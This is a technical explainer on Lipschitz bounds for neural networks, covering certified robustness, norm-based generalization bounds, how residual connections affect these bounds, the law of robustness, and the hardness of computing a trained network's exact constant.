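# Lipschitz bounds on neural networks, and what residual connections do to them

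## What a Lipschitz bound is and what it guarantees

A Lipschitz bound is a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. It is named after the 19th-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who needed such a condition to work out when a differential equation has exactly one solution. Machine learning researchers want these bounds for neural networks mainly to measure a network's capacity (roughly, how complicated a function it can represent) and to prove that a small change to an input, such as faint noise added to a photograph, cannot alter the network's prediction.

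The wish for proof goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that for every network and image tested, it was possible to find a nearly identical image that the network misclassified. In one set of pictures, changes too faint to notice led AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, to label every picture an ostrich. The paper called such inputs adversarial examples. Many defenses followed, but most worked only until someone built a better attack. A proven limit on a network's sensitivity covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

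### The constant, for one number and for many

Take a function f of one variable. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest K for which

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ K · |a − b|

holds for every pair of inputs a and b. For a smooth function, K is the steepness of the steepest point on its graph. The line f(x) = 3x has constant 3, and the sine function has constant 1. The parabola f(x) = x² has no Lipschitz constant at all, since it keeps getting steeper, although between −1 and 1 it has one, namely 2.

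A Lipschitz bound is any proven upper limit on a function's Lipschitz constant. The constant of f(x) = 3x is 3, so 50 is a valid bound but not a useful one. For neural networks, the true constant is usually impractical to compute, and the available bounds can be far above it. A function whose constant is at most 1 is called 1-Lipschitz, and it never increases the distance between two inputs.

A network's input is a long list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, is a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The definition still applies to lists if we replace the absolute values with distances, which can be measured in more than one way. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. Largest-coordinate distance is the largest absolute difference between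 corresponding numbers.

The two distances can differ greatly. Suppose each of the 3072 values in a CIFAR-10 image shifts by 2/255, or two steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The largest-coordinate distance is then 2/255, or about 0.008, while the Euclidean distance is √3072 times as large. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) gives the converted figure as 0.4347, and as 1.739 for a shift of 8/255. A guarantee in one distance therefore has to be converted before it is useful in the other, and with thousands of coordinates the conversion makes it much weaker. Euclidean distance is more common in this literature, and "distance" without a qualifier means Euclidean distance here.

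### Layers and the product bound

The simplest neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a matrix of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), adds a fixed offset, and then applies a simple non-linear function called an activation. The most common activation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. A convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, slides one small set of weights across the picture, which is also equivalent to multiplying by a matrix. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

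The linear part of a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds an offset. The offset cancels when we subtract one output from another, so the Lipschitz constant of this part is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. This factor is the spectral norm of W, written ‖W‖, and it equals W's largest singular value. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second has singular values 2 and 0.5, so its spectral norm and Lipschitz constant are both 2.

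ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1. It preserves the distance between two positive numbers, maps two negative numbers to zero, and moves a positive and a negative number closer together. Since no coordinate difference grows, the distance between two lists of numbers cannot grow. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists a constant of 1 for the hyperbolic tangent and about 1.13 for GELU, which can therefore expand distances slightly. It also corrects the sigmoid's constant from 1, the value given in earlier literature, to 1/4.

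Now put one function after another. If g has constant K₁ and h has constant K₂, then for any inputs u and v the outputs of g lie at most K₁ times the original distance apart, and h multiplies that by at most K₂. The composition h(g(x)) therefore has a constant of at most K₂ · K₁. Applying this along a whole chain of n layers with ReLU activations gives

L = ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖,

the product bound. It needs nothing but the weights, and it holds for every possible input.

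Multiplying the bounds of a network's layers can give a very large bound for the whole network. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* lists a bound for each of AlexNet's eight weight layers, ranging from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. According to the paper, a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist.

The product bound can be loose because it assumes the worst case at every layer. It is exact only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the layers before it have already stretched most. If the first layer doubles one coordinate and halves the other, and the second does the reverse, each has spectral norm 2 and the product bound is 4. But together they return every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained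 Convolutional Networks*, expect the product to be very loose for modern networks because these have so many layers.

If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is at most 1, however deep the network is. Most networks designed for certification use such layers.

### From a bound to a certificate

A Lipschitz bound limits how far the scores can move. To turn that into a statement about the prediction, one more quantity is needed, the margin: the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. (In training and testing, where the right answer is known, the correct class takes the place of the predicted one.)

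Let m be the margin at some input, let L be a Lipschitz bound for the network's scores, and change the input by a distance d. All the scores may shift, but the list of their changes has a length of at most L · d. For the prediction to flip, the leading score has to fall and some rival has to rise until they meet. Say the leader falls by s and the rival rises by t. These two changes are part of the full list, so s² + t² ≤ (L · d)². Under that constraint the sum s + t is largest when the two are equal, each L · d/√2, and it then comes to √2 · L · d. The margin cannot shrink by more than this. The prediction is safe at every distance below

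certified radius = m / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the result in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Luo and colleagues give the general version, in which the factor depends on the choice of distance. For largest-coordinate distance it is 2 instead of √2, because the top score can fall by the full L · d while another score rises by the same amount.

The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.141. With L = 1, certifying that radius requires a margin of about 0.2. With L = 100, even a margin of 0.5 certifies a radius of only 0.0035. That certificate is valid but useless, because the radius is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record (one value moving by one step, a distance of 1/255, or about 0.0039).

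The customary Euclidean radius of 36/255 comes from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), where it was used to match, by volume, the set of changes of at most 2/255 to each value. The Euclidean ball does not contain that whole set, because shifting every value by 2/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 0.43, three times the radius.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness if the Lipschitz constant is also large. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) plot the margins of two classifiers around the same CIFAR-10 image. One is a ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer network with no constraint on its Lipschitz constant. Its margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other is a 1-Lipschitz network, with a certified radius of about 0.24. By the formula above, its margin must be only about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's,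 yet its prediction is guaranteed not to change over more than three times the distance. The formula also implies that the ResNet-56 has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 100, since a smaller constant would not let the margin fall to zero so quickly. This is a single image chosen as an illustration, but the same calculation applies to any image.

A useful guarantee requires both knowing L and training the network to produce margins that are large relative to L. Tsuzuku and colleagues train for such margins by computing a bound L at each step and adding √2 · c · L to the score of every wrong class, where c is the radius they want to certify. The network then does well in training only if the correct class still has the highest score.

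On a small image classifier, training with the handicap raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. Part of the gain came from a tighter bound. The computed bound was about 40 times the estimated true constant for the ordinary network, but 1.42 times for the one trained with the handicap. (The estimate comes from the steepest slopes found, so the true constant may be somewhat higher and these ratios somewhat smaller.) The product bound can therefore be useful only for networks trained with it in mind.

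Once L is known, certifying a prediction takes only one run of the network, because the margin can be computed from the output scores. This speed is the method's main advantage over the alternatives. Exact verification searches for any input within a given distance that changes the prediction. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so the time needed can grow very quickly with network size. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over the predictions for many noisy copies of the input. It works with any classifier, but each prediction takes many runs and the guarantee holds only with a stated probability. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs, often makes it harder to fool but provides no guarantee.

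### Stable is not the same as correct

A certificate guarantees that a prediction will stay the same for nearby inputs, whether or not the prediction is right. As Brau and colleagues point out, a model that is confidently wrong about an input can have a certificate for it, which then guarantees that the model stays wrong throughout the neighborhood. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same scores, and so labels everything "cat", has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and is stable at any radius.

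For this reason, the usual measure of success is certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius. If a network gets 80 of 100 test images right and can certify 60 of those 80 at radius 36/255, its certified robust accuracy at that radius is 60%, even if it also certifies some of the 20 it got wrong. The all-cat classifier scores 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. The measure can understate a network's real robustness, because the bound may be too loose to certify a correct prediction that is in fact stable. If the bound is valid, the measure cannot overstate robustness.

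Researchers also use Lipschitz bounds outside certification, to estimate the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions, to calibrate the noise that protects individual records in differential privacy, and to guarantee that simulations of audio circuits converge.

### Where residual networks come in

The product bound applies to plain chains of layers, but many modern networks consist of residual blocks. A residual block outputs x + g(x), where a skip connection carries the input x forward unchanged and a residual branch g, typically a few ordinary layers, computes the term added to it. This design makes very deep networks much easier to train, and the ResNet-56 that lost its margin so quickly uses it.

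A network with skip connections can still have a Lipschitz bound, because the sum of two Lipschitz functions is Lipschitz. Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a 16-layer residual network on photographs of house numbers, though the radius they could guarantee for more than half of the test images was only 0.029. The remaining question is in which senses residual networks escape such bounds.

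## Lipschitz constants as a measure of capacity: AlexNet and ResNet18

Several theorems use a network's Lipschitz bound to derive a limit on its capacity, meaning how much it can memorize, but most of them cover only plain chains of layers.

Capacity here means the ability to fit labels that contain no pattern. Suppose we give every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. A network can then fit the training set only by memorizing it, and it can only guess on new images. Standard networks reach zero training error on such data. They also reach zero training error with the true labels, but then they classify most new images correctly. A measure that depends only on the architecture has the same value in both cases, so a useful measure has to depend on the trained weights.

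The quantity to explain is the generalization gap, which is a network's test error minus its training error. A generalization bound is a proven upper limit on the test error, usually computed from the training data and the weights.

### Coin flips and covers

Rademacher complexity puts a number on the ability to fit noise. Take n training examples and flip a coin for each, writing εᵢ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then search a class of functions for the member h whose outputs agree best with the flips, and average the result over many rounds of flipping:

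complexity = average of [ the largest value of (1/n) · Σ εᵢ h(xᵢ) that any h in the class reaches ].

If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, the complexity lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 for a class that can match every pattern of flips, and 0 for a single fixed function, whose agreements and disagreements with the flips cancel on average. For a class containing only the constant functions +1 and −1, it is about 0.08 on 100 examples, because one of the two matches whichever side came up more often.

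Nobody can search through all possible neural networks this way, so proofs usually use covering numbers. A cover of a class at scale ε is a list of functions such that every member of the class has outputs within ε of those of some function on the list, measured on the training data. The covering number is the length of the shortest such list. Short lists imply low complexity because, among N functions with outputs between −1 and 1, the best agreement with n coin flips averages at most √(2 ln N / n), which is 0.037 for a thousand functions and 10,000 examples.

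### The bound for chains of layers

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound of this kind for a chain with weight matrices W₁ to Wₖ. Let L be the product bound and let n now stand for the number of training examples. With high probability over the draw of those examples, every such network and every margin threshold γ > 0 satisfy

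test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + roughly B · L · C / (γ · √n).

B is the typical length of an input, and "roughly" hides constants, logarithmic factors and a small term for an unlucky draw. The correction factor is

C = ( Σ (bᵢ / ‖Wᵢ‖)^(2/3) )^(3/2),

where bᵢ measures how far the weights of layer i lie from a reference matrix fixed in advance. It is the sum, over the units of the layer, of the length of each unit's vector of weight differences. For AlexNet the reference can simply be zero.

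L has to be divided by the margin γ to be a useful measure of capacity. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction the same but makes L and all the margins ten times larger. The network would look ten times as complex if measured by L alone, but L/γ does not change. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound with the margin but without the norms is also not valid. Rescaling the weights could make the margins arbitrarily large and shrink the bound toward zero without improving any predictions.

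The proof combines covers for the layers into a cover for the whole network. For one layer, a lemma of Bernard Maurey shows that any weight matrix of limited size is close to an average of a few matrices from a fixed finite list. These averages form the layer's cover, so counting them gives its size.

Lipschitz constants enter the bound when the covers of individual layers are combined into a cover of the whole network. Replacing layer 1 by the nearest entry in its cover shifts its output slightly, and the later layers can stretch that shift by up to the product of their Lipschitz constants. If a network has three layers, each with constant 2, an error of 0.01 after layer 1 can reach 0.04 at the output. Keeping the output error to 0.01 therefore requires a cover of layer 1 that is four times finer. The logarithm of the number of entries in a cover grows with the inverse square of its scale,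 so this logarithm increases sixteenfold. Two standard steps complete the bound. An integral over all scales converts covering numbers into Rademacher complexity, and a margin argument converts that into a bound on test error.

A better proof of the same type could not remove the product of spectral norms from the bound. Bartlett and colleagues show that the class of ReLU chains whose spectral norms multiply to at most r has a Rademacher complexity at least proportional to r. Their lower bound does not contain the factor C, so it may be possible to improve that factor.

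### AlexNet on true and random labels

To test whether the formula tracks generalization in practice, Bartlett and colleagues trained an AlexNet without normalization or regularization on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The product of spectral norms correlated closely with the generalization gap, but the length of the weight vector did not. The product kept growing during training after the gap had leveled off, and dividing it by the margin removed that growth.

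The raw margin distributions looked similar for the networks trained on true and random labels. Dividing the margins by L · C and the size of the data separated the distributions, with random labels giving smaller values. The normalized margins also ranked other tasks sensibly by difficulty. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which many methods reach about 1% test error, came out far easier than CIFAR-10. MNIST with random labels came out slightly harder than CIFAR-10 with random labels. CIFAR-100, which sorts the same kind of photographs into 100 classes, looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, consistent with the network's large test error on it.

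This is decent evidence that the normalized product reflects how hard the data was to fit. However, it compares tasks and doesn't predict error rates, because the plots leave out logarithmic factors. The runs also varied only the data, not the architecture.

Margins were also somewhat related to robustness. When Bartlett and colleagues added random noise to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins, 5.86% of the labels flipped, compared with 0.04% for images with high margins.

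### Why skip connections fall outside

The theorem assumes that each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, and a skip connection breaks that assumption. Bartlett and colleagues suggest using the identity matrix as the reference for a ResNet. This works exactly when the branch is a single matrix B, because x + Bx = (I + B)x, so the whole block is the single matrix I + B. An ordinary block has a ReLU between two matrices in its branch, so it can't be written as a single matrix.

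One can rewrite a residual block as a chain by widening its layers so that they carry x past the ReLU. Since ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, the widened layers must carry both x and −x, which the next layer recombines to recover x. If the branch's two matrices have spectral norms a and b, the widened layers have norms √(2 + a²) and √(2 + b²). For a = b = 0.5 their product is 2.25, while the block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.25. Over eight blocks, 2.25 compounds to about 657 and 1.25 to about 6. A theorem for chains therefore applies after the rewriting, but its bound is about a hundred times larger than the one from the blocks' own bounds.

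In *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022) call many existing results inapplicable or suboptimal for modern architectures. Skip connections are one reason, and convolutional layers are another. A convolutional layer, written as a matrix, repeats the same few weights at every position in the image, and the correction factor C counts every copy. For a 3-by-3 filter on a 32-by-32 image, this inflates b by a factor of at least 341. Graf and colleagues prove a bound for single convolutional layers that counts each weight once, then address skip connections.

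### Covering a residual block

Their method needs two rules:

- Addition: if N₁ functions cover one class within ε₁ and N₂ functions cover another within ε₂, then N₁ · N₂ functions cover all sums of a member of each, within ε₁ + ε₂.
- Composition: if N₁ functions cover the inner class within ε₁, N₂ functions cover the outer class within ε₂ (whatever inner function feeds it), and every outer function has Lipschitz constant at most c, then N₁ · N₂ functions cover all the compositions, within ε₂ + c · ε₁.

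Both follow from pairing the entries of the two lists and checking how far each pair can be from the function it approximates. We can then construct a cover piece by piece for any network built from sums and compositions.

Suppose the branch of a residual block has two layers, a thousand functions cover each layer within 0.1, and the outer layer has Lipschitz constant 2. By the composition rule, a million functions cover the branch within 0.1 + 2 · 0.1 = 0.3. The skip path contains only the identity, so one function covers it exactly. By the addition rule, a million functions also cover the whole block within 0.3. The skip connection doesn't increase the number of functions, but it does increase the bound on how much the block can stretch errors from earlier blocks. That bound is the Lipschitz constant of the skip path plus that of the branch.

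For a full residual network, each layer adds a term to the capacity bound. This term is the product of the Lipschitz bounds of all the blocks, the fraction of the layer's own block bound that comes from the branch, and the layer's ratio b/‖W‖. If a branch has constant 0.25 and its skip path has constant 1, the fraction is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so layers in a block that stays close to the identity contribute less to the bound. Graf and colleagues also derive a bound that depends mainly on the number of parameters, with the norms appearing only inside a logarithm.

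### How much capacity ResNet18 can lose

Graf and colleagues had a capacity bound that covers residual networks, so they could test how much of that capacity a network needs. They trained a modified ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Every 15 training steps, they moved each layer's weights to nearby values that satisfied two caps, one on the layer's Lipschitz constant and one on the distance of the weights from their starting point. They then looked for the tightest pair of caps that did not increase the test error.

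| Data | Caps | Median Lipschitz constant of a layer | Training error | Test error | Norm-based capacity bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 1.63 | 0% | 24% | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| CIFAR-10 | tightest harmless | 0.80 | 6% | 21% | 1.8 × 10⁸ |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 2.17 | 0% | 54% | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| CIFAR-100 | tightest harmless | 0.80 | 36% | 52% | 2.6 × 10⁸ |
| Tiny ImageNet | none | 3.05 | 0% | 62% | 4.5 × 10¹³ |
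| Tiny ImageNet | tightest harmless | 0.80 | 41% | 62% | 8.9 × 10⁸ |

The caps reduced the capacity bound by a factor of about 56 on CIFAR-10, 650 on CIFAR-100 and 50,000 on Tiny ImageNet, without raising the test error. They also reduced the ratio of capacity used on the hardest task to that used on the easiest from 4,500 to about five. So most of the extra capacity that networks use for harder tasks seems unnecessary. Tightening the caps further raised the test error, and more steeply on the harder tasks.

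The generalization gap also shrank, from 54 to 16 percentage points on CIFAR-100, but mainly because the capped network stopped fitting its training data. Graf and colleagues chose the caps using test error. This is reasonable for finding out what is possible, but it means the drop from 24% to 21% on CIFAR-10 may not fully carry over to new images.

They also left out batch normalization, a common operation that rescales a layer's values using the statistics of the current batch of examples. When those values vary little, the rescaling needs a very large Lipschitz constant, and capping it could defeat the purpose of normalizing. Leaving out batch normalization noticeably increased test error, so these results describe a weaker network than the ResNet18 people normally use.

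The bound based on counting parameters hardly changed with the caps, falling from 880 to 780 on CIFAR-10. It is by far the smaller bound, but it doesn't reflect the difference between the capped and uncapped networks.

### The law of robustness

Covers can also show that a network must be steep. If a class of functions has few parameters, a fairly short list covers it, and a short list of gently varying functions is unlikely to contain one that fits a lot of noise. A small network that does fit the noise therefore has to have a large Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, made this precise. For n training points in d dimensions and a model with p parameters, they proved, up to logarithmic factors, that

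Lipschitz constant ≥ about (ε/σ) · √(nd/p).

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The labels are noisy. Even the best possible predictor has an average squared error of σ² > 0, and the model's training error is at most σ² − ε, so it must have fitted some of the noise.
- The model's output varies in a Lipschitz way with its parameters, and no parameter is larger than some polynomial in n and d.
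- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. This means that any function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant on random inputs: the chance that it differs from its average by more than t is at most 2 · exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. High-dimensional Gaussian data has this property, and so do points spread evenly over a sphere.

To see where the formula comes from, consider a single function with Lipschitz constant L, and labels of +1 and −1 in similar numbers. The function is nearly constant, so its value is rarely far enough from its average to reach both +1 and −1, and the chance that it matches all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters can be covered by about exp(p) functions, ignoring logarithms in the exponent. The chance that any of them fits is then at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is negligible unless L is at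 least about √(nd/p).

MNIST has n = 60,000 training images with d = 784 pixels each. If the theorem applied to it with ε/σ and all constants equal to 1, a model with 60,000 parameters, one per image, would need a Lipschitz constant of at least 28. With a million parameters the minimum would be about 7, and with 47 million it would be 1. Bubeck and Sellke show that this bound is nearly the best possible, because a sum of n smooth bumps, one centered on each data point, fits the data with a modest Lipschitz constant and only n(d + 1) parameters.

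Real images probably occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke also apply their law with an "effective" dimension, in a discussion they call highly speculative. In earlier experiments with adversarial training on MNIST, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law gives 1 to 10 million parameters.

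For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they estimate that a robust model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion, so they suggest that robust ImageNet models might be missing simply because networks were too small. Their estimate assumes an effective dimension in the thousands. They also cite a published estimate of about 40, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million parameters, a size already in use, so the ImageNet figure is too uncertain to explain much.

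This law also applies to residual networks, because Bubeck and Sellke allow connections from any layer to any later one. For a network of depth D, the bound weakens to √(nd/(Dp)), although the dependence on depth almost disappears if the product bound is at most polynomially large. The law sets only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so it allows a large network to be smooth but does not guarantee it.

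Later work has relaxed most of the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removed the assumption about the inputs, but the resulting bound is much weaker. According to the survey in *Does Order Matter* (2026), the minimum Lipschitz constant for general bounded data is of order n^(1/d), which is about 1.01 for MNIST. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) kept the original rate under a weaker form of isoperimetry and extended the law to models with several outputs. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derived a version for classifiers, which again need on the order of nd parameters.

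The law does not hold in general without the limit on parameter size, because Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks with enormous weights that break it. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proved the law for two-layer ReLU networks with no limit on the weights, up to one logarithmic factor.

### Objections to norm-based bounds

The main objections are to the upper bounds on test error rather than to the law of robustness, which is about steepness. The first is that these bounds are usually vacuous, meaning that they only limit the error rate to some number above 100%. The original AlexNet has a product bound of about 790,000. With a million training examples and every other factor set to 1, the term in Bartlett and colleagues' theorem is 790, and bringing it below 1 would take more than 600 billion examples. Graf and colleagues' capped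 networks have capacity bounds above 100 million, although the quantity being bounded cannot exceed 1.

Graf and colleagues concede the point but defend the bounds as measuring tools, since their norms rise with task difficulty even when the total is absurdly large. Another response is to replace the worst case with measurements. *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation* (Wei and Ma, 2019) uses the sizes of the hidden layers' values and of the network's internal slopes at the training examples. When these quantities are small, the bound grows polynomially rather than exponentially with depth, and the framework includes residual networks. On a 16-layer residual network, the bound's main term was far larger without batch normalization than with it, which fits the observation that batch normalization improves test error. The theorem requires smooth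 activations, so it does not directly cover ReLU. Slopes at the training examples also cannot certify a prediction, because a certificate has to hold for unmeasured inputs too.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed that the bounds can grow with the training set even as test error falls, which is a more serious problem than their size. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST with varying amounts of data, always until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43) for m training examples, but the product of spectral norms grew about as fast as m, and the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With 16 times as much data, test error dropped to about 30% of its original value while the bounds rose more than sixfold. These networks used a batch size of 1, and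 the problem was less severe with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, the technique behind nearly all such bounds. It requires training error and true error to be close for every network that training might produce, on every dataset outside a small excluded set. They show this failing on a task where two classes of points lie on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. A wide two-layer network learns to separate the classes with a small test error. But if every training point is moved to the other sphere and its label is switched, the network gets all of the moved points wrong, even though they follow the same distribution as ordinary data. A bound that has to cover such datasets cannot guarantee an error much below 100%. The network's decision boundary is simple overall but has small kinks around the training points, which ruin the bound without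 affecting ordinary test points.

They proved the same failure for a linear classifier, even when considering only classifiers that training could produce. The result applies to two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training error and true error in both directions, as existing techniques do. It leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularization, such as Graf and colleagues' capped networks, although the bounds for those networks are vacuous anyway.

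A bound could be far too large and still rank networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this for more than 40 measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven choices, including depth, width, learning rate and batch size, with three settings each, which gave 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Repetitions and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. They trained the networks to the same low training loss, then checked whether a higher value of each measure went with a larger generalization gap. The score is a rank correlation, from −1 for a perfectly reversed order to 1 for perfect agreement.

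The spectral measure based on Bartlett and colleagues' bound scored −0.537, so it ordered about three out of four pairs of networks wrongly. Among networks that differed only in depth, it scored −0.908, because each extra layer multiplies the measure by another factor, while the deeper networks in this collection had smaller gaps. The correlation was also negative for each of the other six choices, including −0.762 for dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and −0.665 for learning rate, so depth does not fully explain the overall score. Measures of how far one can disturb the weights before training error rises scored best, with one version reaching 0.484.

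This does not refute the theorem, since a valid upper bound can rank networks badly. Jiang and colleagues also found that the spectral measure was more informative about the gap than the other norm measures they compared, mostly because it reflected depth, but the relationship had the opposite sign from what the theory suggests. The results do not contradict the AlexNet experiments either. Bartlett and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and changed the data, whereas Jiang and colleagues compared many architectures and training methods on the same data. The product of spectral norms seems to be informative when only the data changes, but misleading across different architectures and training methods.

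Other comparisons have not supported Lipschitz constants as a measure of capacity either. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures and found none that was reliable in every setting across CIFAR-10 and the house-number photographs. In *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (2021), spectral norms did consistently worse than measures based on the effective rank of the weights.

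Recent papers mostly accept this conclusion. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) and *Bound to Disagree* (2026) both describe norm-based bounds as vacuous and sometimes negatively correlated with generalization, citing Jiang and colleagues for the correlation. *Bound to Disagree* adds that some of the bounds cannot be computed because they contain unknown constants or require the inputs to be bounded. Theorists still work with the product. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) centers on it, again divided by the margin, and *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) notes that most norm-based results still depend on a product of weight norms. The same paper mentions non-vacuous bounds, but for two-layer networks.

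Some of the trouble may come from multiplying layer by layer rather than from Lipschitz constants as such. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, the path norm, which adds up the contributions of all routes through the network, scored +0.373 and had the right sign for all seven choices. *Hidden Synergy* (Biswas, 2024) uses the closely related 1-path-norm, which multiplies the absolute weights along each route from input to output and sums the products. The 1-path-norm is itself a Lipschitz bound when input distance is the largest coordinate difference and output distance is the sum of absolute differences. For these distances, it is never worse than the product bound.

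In the earlier two-layer example, the first layer doubles one coordinate and halves the other, and the second layer undoes this. With these distances, the product bound is 5, while the 1-path-norm is 2, which is the true Lipschitz constant. Biswas extends the idea to a simplified residual block and proves an even tighter bound for networks made of such blocks.

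## Computing the constant of a trained network, and a certifier that got it wrong

The 1-path-norm happens to give the exact Lipschitz constant of the two-layer example, but no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the exact constant for every network unless P = NP. Computing one small constant by hand helps show why.

A ReLU unit is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs zero. Once we fix which units are on, the network multiplies its input by a single matrix and adds an offset. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among the matrices for all the on-off patterns that some input produces.

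Let W₁ have the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and let W₂ have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both have spectral norm 3, so the product bound for W₂ · ReLU(W₁x) is 9. With two hidden units there are four patterns, and all four occur:

| Units that are on | Rows of the resulting matrix | Spectral norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| both | (6, 1) and (3, 2) | 6.95 |
| first only | (6, 0) and (3, 0) | 6.71 |
| second only | (0, 1) and (0, 2) | 2.24 |
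| neither | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 0 |

The true constant is 6.95, so the product bound is about 30% too high. W₁ stretches most along the first axis, while W₂ stretches most along the diagonal, 45 degrees away, so no input is stretched by the full factor of 3 both times.

### Why nobody computes it exactly

Two units have four patterns, but a hundred units can have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. This means that a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast way to solve every problem in the large class NP. In a network with one hidden layer and one output that adds up the hidden units, the slope at any input is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on. Finding the steepest slope therefore means finding the subset of vectors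 with the longest sum, which is an NP-hard problem.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) report in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating the constant of a three-layer ReLU network to within any fixed factor is also NP-hard. They also report that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, going through all of a network's linear pieces is essentially the best possible method, even when the input has few dimensions. A network with ℓ layers, d inputs and at most n units per hidden layer has up to about n^((ℓ−1)d) such pieces.

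These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be easier. Exact solvers based on integer programming exist, but their running time can grow exponentially, so people use bounds for large networks.

### How the error compounds with depth

Scaman and Virmaux also estimated how much the product bound can overestimate at each layer. Suppose every layer stretches one direction far more than all others, and that these directions are random. The ReLUs between two layers can bring the directions closer together by switching coordinates off, but in wide layers at most a fraction 1/π of the stretch gets through. Five weight layers have four sets of activations between them, so the product bound would be about π⁴ ≈ 97 times too high. Real layers are less extreme, and accounting for alignment could tighten the bound by at most this factor.

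They built a method called SeqLip on this idea. It splits each weight matrix's stretch between the activations on either side, finds the worst on-off pattern for each set of activations separately, and multiplies the results. They tested it on networks with two inputs, where a fine grid search comes close to the true constant.

| Weight layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
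| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

From 4 to 10 layers, the constant grew less than threefold while the product bound grew almost 600-fold. SeqLip removed much of the excess, but its 10-layer figure is still over 100 times too high. On AlexNet (with different weights from those behind the 790,000 figure), the product bound was 36 million and SeqLip gave 5.45 million. The SeqLip number is approximate because, for large layers, the method searches greedily and keeps only the 200 largest singular values. A greedy search can miss the worst pattern and return too small a number, so its result cannot be used in a certificate.

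### Semidefinite programming

The product bound uses only the fact that ReLU never stretches a distance. ReLU also never reverses direction: when its input rises, its output rises or stays the same. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, explain what this is worth with a difference of two units, such as

f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x).

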